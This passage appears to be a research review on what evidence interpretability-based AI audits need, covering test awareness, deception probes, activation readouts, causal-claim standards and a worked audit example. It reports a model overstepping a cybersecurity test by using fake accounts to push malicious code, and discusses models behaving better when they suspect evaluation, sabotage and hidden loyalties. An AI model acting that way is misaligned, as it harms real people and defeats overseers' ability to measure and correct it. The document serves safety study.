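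The main criticism from cheema is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of test awareness's effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of audit transcripts, and test awareness prevents all misbehaviour in the 43% where awareness scores 6 or more. Then the rate in the remaining transcripts is 1% / 0.57, or about 1.8%, which would be a better estimate of how often the model misbehaves when it doesn't suspect a test. If the tools miss some of the awareness, the true rate is higher still. If awareness makes no difference, the 1% needs no correction.

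Comparing misbehaviour in high-scoring and low-scoring transcripts wouldn't settle which of these is right, because the scenarios that look most like tests may also contain the strongest incentives to misbehave. Suppressing test awareness in the same scenarios would be more informative, though the problems with steering described above would still apply.

#### A disagreement about better behaviour

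The same uncertainty affects the interpretation of a real incident. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

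Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. But they disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised that they were being evaluated. Both explanations fit the same behaviour, so repeating the test can't decide between them. If better training is the reason, the good behaviour should continue in ordinary use.

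Causal claims also matter when a developer investigates why a model did something harmful. Nanda imagines catching a model that has put a serious security flaw into important monitoring code. The model might have been confused, and he argues that people won't respond properly without a rigorous case for what happened and why. In the four break-ins that Anthropic investigated, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. The conclusion about recklessness is a causal claim. The absence claim about concealment covers only four cases, which makes it far easier to support than one about everything a model might do.

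### Probes for deception

Auditors can use a probe for deception to rank transcripts for review or to monitor a model while it runs. Both uses require only that the probe predict deception. Nanda found that linear probes beat sparse autoencoders for known concepts, which is a reason to prefer linear probes for these uses.

The right training data for a deception probe is hard to get. A false answer is deceptive only if the model in some sense has the right answer and gives another. Researchers can create clear examples by telling a model to lie, but then a probe may learn to detect the instruction. It could score almost perfectly on new examples made in the same way and still miss a model that deceives without being told to.

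Shi and Xu and colleagues tested probes for moral questions and found that they often did much worse on unfamiliar material. This gives reason to worry that deception probes could fail in the same way, but we can't estimate how often from these results because the probes did not target deception.

Even a probe that transfers well produces mostly false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and that one transcript in 10,000 is deceptive. In a collection of 481 million transcripts, the size of the one Anthropic searched, the probe would flag about 46,000 deceptive transcripts and 4.8 million honest ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. The probe would still help auditors choose which transcripts to read, because the flagged ones would contain deception about 94 times as often as the whole collection,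 but a flag alone would not establish that the model deceived anyone.

A low score has a different weakness, because we can't conclude from it that an answer is honest unless we know how often the probe misses the relevant kind of deception. This is the sensitivity problem again on a smaller scale.

### Translating activations into text

Probes can only detect properties that someone has chosen in advance. Several newer tools instead turn an activation into words. The ones Barez and colleagues survey include Patchscopes, which uses the language model itself to explain its intermediate representations, and LatentQA, which fine-tunes a language model to describe activations.

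The Jacobian lens, from Anthropic's interpretability team, is a simpler tool for reading out concepts from a model's intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in one vector changes when each number in an earlier vector changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many token positions to produce one linear map for each layer. The map converts an activation into a list of tokens. For example, the list can include "France" while a model works out the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower.

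The average can be unreliable because some positions contribute very noisy values. Anthropic therefore developed a version, the J++ lens, that groups similar activations, fits a separate Jacobian to each group and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, the weights mostly discard the groups that give poor readouts. The J++ lens then filters out spurious tokens. In Anthropic's preliminary tests, it was more reliable than the original at finding intermediate steps that the model used in its reasoning.

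Those tests are positive controls, because researchers must already know the intermediate step to judge whether the lens has found it. They support using the lens to generate hypotheses about what a model is working out. An auditor's task is harder because the important thought may be one nobody expected. A concept's absence from the readout is also ambiguous, because the model may not represent it or the filtering may have removed it.

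Tools that describe activations in whole sentences are easier to understand but may be harder to check, because a language model can produce plausible descriptions by guessing. Suppose the describer labels the activation at "cabinet" in "The keys near the cabinet" as "a plural subject, awaiting a verb". If it has seen the phrase, or can infer it from the activation, it could write this without detecting any representation that the model being studied uses for number. One test is to replace the activation with the one from "The key near the cabinet" while keeping everything else the describer sees the same. A faithful description should then change to "singular". Another test is to compare the descriptions with the guesses of a model that sees only the text.

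Passing these tests would support the claim that the model encodes a representation, but not that the model uses it. For example, a readout could correctly identify test awareness in a Mythos 5.2 transcript even if that awareness had no effect on the model's behavior.

### How METR and Anthropic judge the evidence

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agree that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their main reason is that the models' capabilities were limited, and they give less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

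They also doubt that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This doubt about sensitivity applies directly to the claim that unknown severe misalignment is very unlikely. An argument from limited capabilities doesn't depend on that claim, since a model that can't cause catastrophic harm is safe in this respect whatever its dispositions. But that argument gets weaker as models become more capable, so later audits will depend more on evidence about dispositions.

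METR based its October review only on the internal version of Anthropic's report and describes the review as relatively lightweight. It assessed the company's argument but did not examine the models afresh. METR (2026) also used its own measurements of Claude Opus 4.6 when reviewing an earlier risk report on that model. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review, but METR reports that there were no redactions and that none of its conclusions changed. The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public one, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

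Anthropic has also become less confident. In its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It changed the rating because of behaviour observed in the incidents in cybersecurity tests, not because of a finding from the models' activations.

Outside reviewers have no agreed way to check interpretability results. Lan and colleagues cite two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network performs the same task. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their results could not be compared because their methods differed. An auditor who had read only one of the first two studies would not have known that the other contradicted it.

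Nevertheless, developers expect to depend more on internal evidence. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the company's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand networks completely to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, partly because models' outputs and written reasoning may reveal less in future. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

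Lindsey is more positive about tools that translate activations into text than about fully explaining a model's mechanisms. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly notes, about monitoring in general, that many techniques are new and that their "efficacy and limits are poorly understood".

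## What should an audit require before it relies on an internal representation?

Auditors have to decide for themselves how much evidence about a model's internals is enough. Several proposed standards would make that decision less arbitrary, but some researchers disagree about whether an auditor needs a causal account.

### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that researchers often report a good score as if it established a cause. For example, a researcher might conclude from a large patching effect that the model normally relies on the patched heads. That conclusion assumes that the patch doesn't work through a dormant pathway, and the size of the effect can't be used to test that assumption.

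Lin and Liu would require researchers to:

1. State in the abstract whether they are claiming a cause or only an association.
2. Name the strategy that supports a causal claim, such as activation patching.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each one.
4. Test each core assumption, show how the conclusion would change without it, or say what finding would count against it.
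5. Discuss what remains of the conclusion if key assumptions fail.

The habit of stating assumptions explicitly comes from econometrics, but an audit can adopt it without using econometrics' statistical methods. For example, an auditor who subtracts a steering vector to suppress test awareness would have to write down the assumption that the vector changes nothing else relevant, so that readers know what to challenge.

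Lin and Liu examined two samples to show that such statements are rare. One coder searched the main text of 10 papers, and two coders judged 30 papers from their abstracts and publication details. Lin and Liu report that no paper in either sample has a section on identification assumptions. Only the sample of 10 can support this, because an abstract doesn't show whether a paper contains such a section. Six of those 10 papers did partly discuss their assumptions.

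Researchers may have tested their assumptions even when the section is missing from their paper. Lin and Liu's survey records no falsifiability test for the paper on the indirect object circuit, but Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete and reported that it failed the test. The survey is therefore better evidence that a reporting convention is missing than that researchers don't run the tests.

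One objection is that authors would fill the new section with boilerplate. Lin and Liu accept the risk and want reviewers to look for substantive assumptions and tests. Another objection is that interpretability is engineering and doesn't need causal science. They reply that engineers can avoid the requirement by describing their results without causal language. Auditors can't always avoid causal language, because some of their decisions depend on why a model behaved as it did.

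### Matching the claim to the experiment

Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers place every claim on one of three levels, taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They illustrate the levels with a model that refuses harmful requests. Here h is an activation, and do(h := h′) means the experimenter sets it to h′.

| Level | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Does the activation predict refusal? | P(refusal given h) differs from P(refusal) |
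| Intervention | Does changing the activation change how often the model refuses? | P(refusal given do(h := h′)) differs from P(refusal) |
| Counterfactual | The model complied with this harmful prompt. Would it have refused if the activation had been different? | The outcome for the same prompt with only that activation changed |

Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could interpret about half of the claims as stronger than the evidence supported. They attribute this partly to researchers using the same words in different ways. For example, they treat "encodes" as a word that can suggest a counterfactual claim, while many researchers use it to mean only that a probe can predict the property. The figure therefore includes ambiguous wording as well as overclaiming.

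Auditors often want to make counterfactual claims, such as "the model held back in this transcript because it recognised the test". Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable without further assumptions. An auditor can rerun the same prompt with the same random choices and change a single activation, which has no equivalent for patients in a medical trial. But the auditor still has to decide what to change the activation to, and nobody knows exactly what it would have been if the model hadn't recognised the test.

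The levels are too coarse to be a complete standard. Steering with a very large vector and swapping two natural activations are both interventions, but the swap is much better evidence about what the model does on ordinary inputs.

### Registering predictions before the test

Researchers who look for a representation can choose among many layers, directions and steering strengths. If they test 15 false hypotheses, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. They can guard against this by registering the prediction, the analysis and the threshold for success before collecting the data.

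In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud built a three-stage procedure for testing mechanistic claims and tried it on small recurrent networks. The claim concerned dimensions of the network's state that don't vary with the input. Bugaud first used the claim to make blind predictions about 300 new networks, with 97.8% precision and 92.0% recall. Bugaud then altered the networks' weights, with controls for confounds, and the proposed mechanism broke in all 393 cases. Finally, Bugaud kept every setting fixed and tested the claim at 12.5 times the original scale, where it held in all 160 cases.

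Thirteen of Bugaud's 15 candidate hypotheses failed the registered thresholds, which suggests that the thresholds were demanding. Bugaud could test hundreds of small networks, while an auditor usually has one large model, but the auditor can still register predictions about new scenarios. However, registration doesn't protect against a wrong interpretation. The learned MLP direction in GPT-2 Small kept its effect on new names and templates, so a registered prediction about that effect could have succeeded even though the model doesn't normally use the direction.

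### Error bounds that survive repeated checks

Auditors often watch results as they arrive and stop when the answer seems clear. This makes an ordinary confidence interval invalid, because it assumes they fixed the number of runs in advance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives bounds that remain valid however often auditors check the results.

Suppose each run gets a score between 0 and 1, and δ is the acceptable probability that the bound is wrong. If the auditor fixes the number of runs n in advance, the average score is within

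√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ. To allow for repeated checks, Asiaee divides δ among all the points at which the auditor might stop. The share for n runs is

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

These shares add up to δ, and each one replaces δ in the formula above. After 2,000 runs with δ = 5%, the margin is 3.0 percentage points for a fixed number of runs and 7.0 points with repeated checks.

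A more complicated method gives narrower bounds when the scores vary little. Asiaee tested both methods on a 13-head version of the indirect object circuit. The complicated method took 102 runs to establish that patching these heads restored at least 90% of the clean behaviour, while the simple one took 1,875. An auditor who tests K components and reports the best one can correct for the multiple tests by replacing δ with δ/K for each component. Auditors can also test likely failures more often if they reweight the results to match the original mix of cases.

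The bound applies only to the interventions the auditor chose. Asiaee compressed a small network that classifies handwritten digits and compared it with the original after swapping some of their internal units. The two agreed in 99.0% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 68.9% when the chance was 50%.

Asiaee acknowledges that the method does not address identification, so a narrow bound can describe an effect that the model never produces by itself. Because scores must lie between 0 and 1, a learned direction with three times the effect of the whole activation would score 1, the same as one that matched it exactly. Auditors should therefore report the original effects too, since the score can hide this warning sign.

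### Graded verdicts and shared review

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*, from a project website, replaces a simple "established" or "not established" with five grades. The main requirements, which accumulate from one grade to the next, are:

| Grade | Main evidence required |
|---|---|
| Proposed | A testable claim and at least one measurement |
| Causally suggestive | Disrupting the mechanism affects the behaviour more than disrupting random components of the same size |
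| Mechanistically supported | The mechanism can produce the behaviour by itself, the effect is specific, and the result replicates |
| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the result holds for new prompts or model sizes |
| Validated within scope | The account is complete, and a new quantitative prediction has come true |

Two other verdicts are "underdetermined", for evidence that fits several explanations, and "disconfirmed", for evidence that contradicts the claim. The weakest kind of evidence limits the grade, so a strong result in one area can't make up for a failure in another. Each verdict also includes the claim's scope and the main gap in the evidence.

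The order of the grades causes problems. A claim can't leave the lowest grade until somebody shows that the mechanism is necessary, but ablation can make an important component look unnecessary, as it did with GPT-2 Small's name movers. A probe used only for prediction would also stay at the lowest grade, however reliable it was. The grades also depend on judgement. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 2* treats Meng and colleagues' edits as evidence that particular MLPs are necessary for recalling facts, although Hase and colleagues found that such edits work in almost any layer.

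Barez and colleagues propose a more quantitative evaluation. For example, they define necessity as the share of performance lost when a component is ablated, and compare it with the share lost when random components of the same size are ablated. They also propose repeating the analysis with different random seeds, settings and paraphrases, and reporting both favourable and unfavourable results. They admit that the thresholds for success may have little theoretical basis.

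To track claims after publication, Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for replications, criticisms and failed attempts, which researchers now tend to leave in forum threads or private messages. The platform would link each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on, and warn people following the claim if an assumption turned out to be false. An auditor about to rely on a "deception" feature could then check whether anyone had found cases that it misses.

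Reviewers would gradually turn common lessons into guidelines. Lan and colleagues compare these guidelines with MIAME, which sets minimum reporting requirements for a type of genetics experiment, and GRADE, which rates the certainty of medical evidence. Critics may worry that standards would restrict a young field, so Lan and colleagues want them to be minimal and open to revision. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. The platform has no users yet, and its value depends on researchers doing unglamorous checking work.

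### The pragmatic view

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposes judging methods mainly by what they achieve. The team recommends choosing a *proxy task*, a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards a larger safety goal, and trying the simplest method first. In the team's main example, the measured rate of misalignment rose from 0% to about 8% when Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its awareness of being tested, although the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model.

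The team's experience with sparse autoencoders also led them to this view. They spent months improving how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations, but didn't know how useful a given improvement was. They learned more when they tested whether probes built from sparse autoencoder features worked better on unfamiliar data, and found that they mostly did not.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations under which the method would still fail on the real goal. The DeepMind team itself gives the example of a lie detector that detects only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and so could do perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The team also acknowledges that when someone suppresses a model's test awareness, it is hard to verify that the change in behaviour isn't a side effect.

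The two views are therefore closer than their slogans suggest. Under both, researchers should make predictions that could fail and test them under new conditions. The DeepMind team even counts causal predictions as proxy tasks. For instance, if refusal depends on a single direction, removing that direction should make a model comply with harmful requests.

Researchers differ on how much understanding an auditor needs beyond measured success. *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* contrasts the pragmatic approach with that of Leo Gao, who wants to find circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour because he expects deeper understanding to carry over better when models change.

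Measured success can be enough to justify using a monitor but not to explain an incident, because several explanations may predict the same behaviour. The evidence required should also depend on what the auditor is deciding. The 8% result was a good reason to distrust the original 0%, even if the vector affected more than test awareness. If the rate had stayed at 0%, an auditor would have needed much stronger evidence before being reassured by it.

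### Minimum evidence for three kinds of claim

The table is a synthesis of these proposals and of the experimental failures that motivated them. No single source proposes it.

| | Predictive monitor | Causal explanation | Claim of absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Example** | A high score means that the model is probably deceiving someone | The model behaved well because it recognised a test | The model has no secret loyalty |
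| **Controls** | A classifier that sees only the text | Random and related vectors of the same size, whole-state patching at the same location, and clamping of later neurons | Models without the disposition, to count false alarms |
| **Held-out conditions** | New topics, wording and kinds of deception, at a realistic frequency | New scenarios, with the layer, strength and threshold registered in advance | Planted dispositions of kinds the searchers haven't practised on |
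| **Positive control** | Known deception that nobody instructed the model to produce | A similar model in which the cause is known | Planted dispositions in copies of the audited model, with searchers who don't know which copies have them |
| **Reporting** | Missed cases and false alarms, with error bounds | Every intervention tried, original effect sizes with error bounds, assumptions and remaining explanations | The share of planted dispositions found, with error bounds, and what the search didn't cover |

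The positive controls matter most for claims of absence, which depend on whether the search would have found the representation if it were there. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) similarly calls for tests on networks whose mechanisms researchers already know.

### A worked example

Suppose an auditor gives a model coding tasks in which it could sabotage its developer's work. The auditor's draft report claims that a probe can detect when the model recognises a test, that recognising tests prevents the model from sabotaging code, and that the model has no secret loyalty to an outside group. The numbers below are invented.

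#### The probe

The auditor collects 400 transcripts from new kinds of task. In half of them, the model eventually writes that it is probably being tested. The probe reads only activations from before that point. It catches 170 of these 200 transcripts (85%) and wrongly flags 20 of the other 200 (10%). A classifier given only the same text catches 120, with the same number of false alarms.

The auditor registered a minimum detection rate of 75%. The exact 95% interval for the probe's detection rate is 79% to 90%, so the probe passes. However, this result covers only test recognition that the model eventually puts into words. The probe would also be a poor monitor of ordinary use. If the model suspected a test in 1% of ordinary conversations, only about 8% of the probe's flags would be correct.

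#### The causal explanation

The auditor then runs each of five conditions 2,000 times on new tasks. The intervals use Asiaee's simple bound for a fixed number of runs, with δ = 1% for each condition so that all five intervals hold together with 95% confidence.

| Intervention | Sabotage rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0–4.1% |
| Subtract the test-awareness vector | 12.0% | 8.4–15.6% |
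| Subtract a random vector of the same size | 0.7% | 0–4.3% |
| Subtract a "caution" vector of the same size | 9.0% | 5.4–12.6% |
| Copy the whole activation from a matching prompt that doesn't look like a test | 1.5% | 0–5.1% |

Subtracting the test-awareness vector clearly increases sabotage, more than a random vector does. This could be enough for Mechanistic Validity's "causally suggestive" grade. But the claim that recognising tests normally prevents sabotage fails the stricter requirements in the synthesis table. The "caution" vector has a similar effect, so subtracting the test-awareness vector might increase sabotage by making the model less careful. Copying a natural activation has no clear effect, which suggests steering may push the model into a state it doesn't normally reach.

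The explanation could still be true. The model might detect tests through several layers or tokens together, in which case copying one activation wouldn't be enough. The auditor could check this by copying activations at several locations at once.

The intervals also assume that the auditor fixed the number of runs in advance. If the auditor checked the results repeatedly instead, the same simple method would give a margin of 7.2 points. The interval for the test-awareness vector would then start at 4.8% and the interval without steering would extend to 7.7%. Because these intervals overlap, the auditor could no longer use them to establish that steering increased sabotage, and would need more runs or Asiaee's narrower bounds.

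#### The claim of absence

A search of the model's activations finds no secret loyalty. To measure the search's sensitivity, the developer plants secret loyalties in 20 copies of the model and mixes them with unmodified copies. A separate team uses the same tools and finds 14 of the 20, a sensitivity of 70%.

Suppose an auditor initially put the chance of a secret loyalty at 10%, and registered a target of getting it below 5% if a search found nothing. If the search raises no false alarms, a sensitivity of 70% would reduce the probability to 3.2%. But if that sensitivity comes from finding 14 of 20 planted loyalties, its 95% interval runs from 46% to 88%. At 46% the probability would still be 5.7%, so the claim doesn't reliably meet the target. Finding 28 of 40 would raise the lower end of the interval to about 53%, which is just enough, but only for loyalties as easy to find as the planted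 ones.

The auditor can therefore keep the claim about the probe, with its limits. The auditor can also report that a strong intervention on test awareness increases sabotage, but not that test awareness normally prevents it. The auditor should report finding no secret loyalty using a search that would have missed about 30% of the planted ones, rather than report that the model has no secret loyalty.

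### Cost, access and legal requirements

The causal tests in this example take 10,000 runs, and the developer must train at least 20 modified copies of the model to support the claim of absence. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that a full evaluation may take too many resources for large studies, and Lan and colleagues say the same of exhaustive tests on the most capable models. Asiaee's narrower bounds reduced the number of runs by a factor of 10 to 30 in his experiments, but they don't reduce the work of training models with planted dispositions. Auditors can reduce the work more by testing only the claims that could change their decision. If they would recommend the same restrictions whether or not test awareness prevents sabotage, they don't need to establish the cause.

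Outside auditors also need different access for each kind of claim. They can check a monitor with a set of labelled transcripts and the monitor's scores, as long as the developer doesn't choose the transcripts. For causal tests, they must be able to change activations during a run. Measuring a search's sensitivity requires training copies of the model. An auditor who can only send prompts and read replies can't run causal tests or measure a search's sensitivity.

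A developer that won't release a model's weights could still run experiments that an outside auditor designed and registered. The auditor would have to either supervise the runs or trust the developer to carry them out faithfully. Lan and colleagues' platform would be less useful here because its users can't replicate an experiment on a model they can't access.

No law or developer's safety framework appears to set an evidence standard of this kind yet. Lan and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that interpretability had no standard system for auditing experiments, and that regulators increasingly require transparency about AI systems' behaviour. But a developer might satisfy a transparency requirement with behavioural tests, or with a plausible explanation that nobody has checked against the model's computation.

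Lan and colleagues list several obstacles to official standards, including who should write them and how to enforce them without discouraging new methods. Reporting rules would probably be easier to agree on than thresholds. For example, a regulator could require developers to publish how many planted dispositions their search missed, even if no one has agreed yet on how many misses are acceptable.
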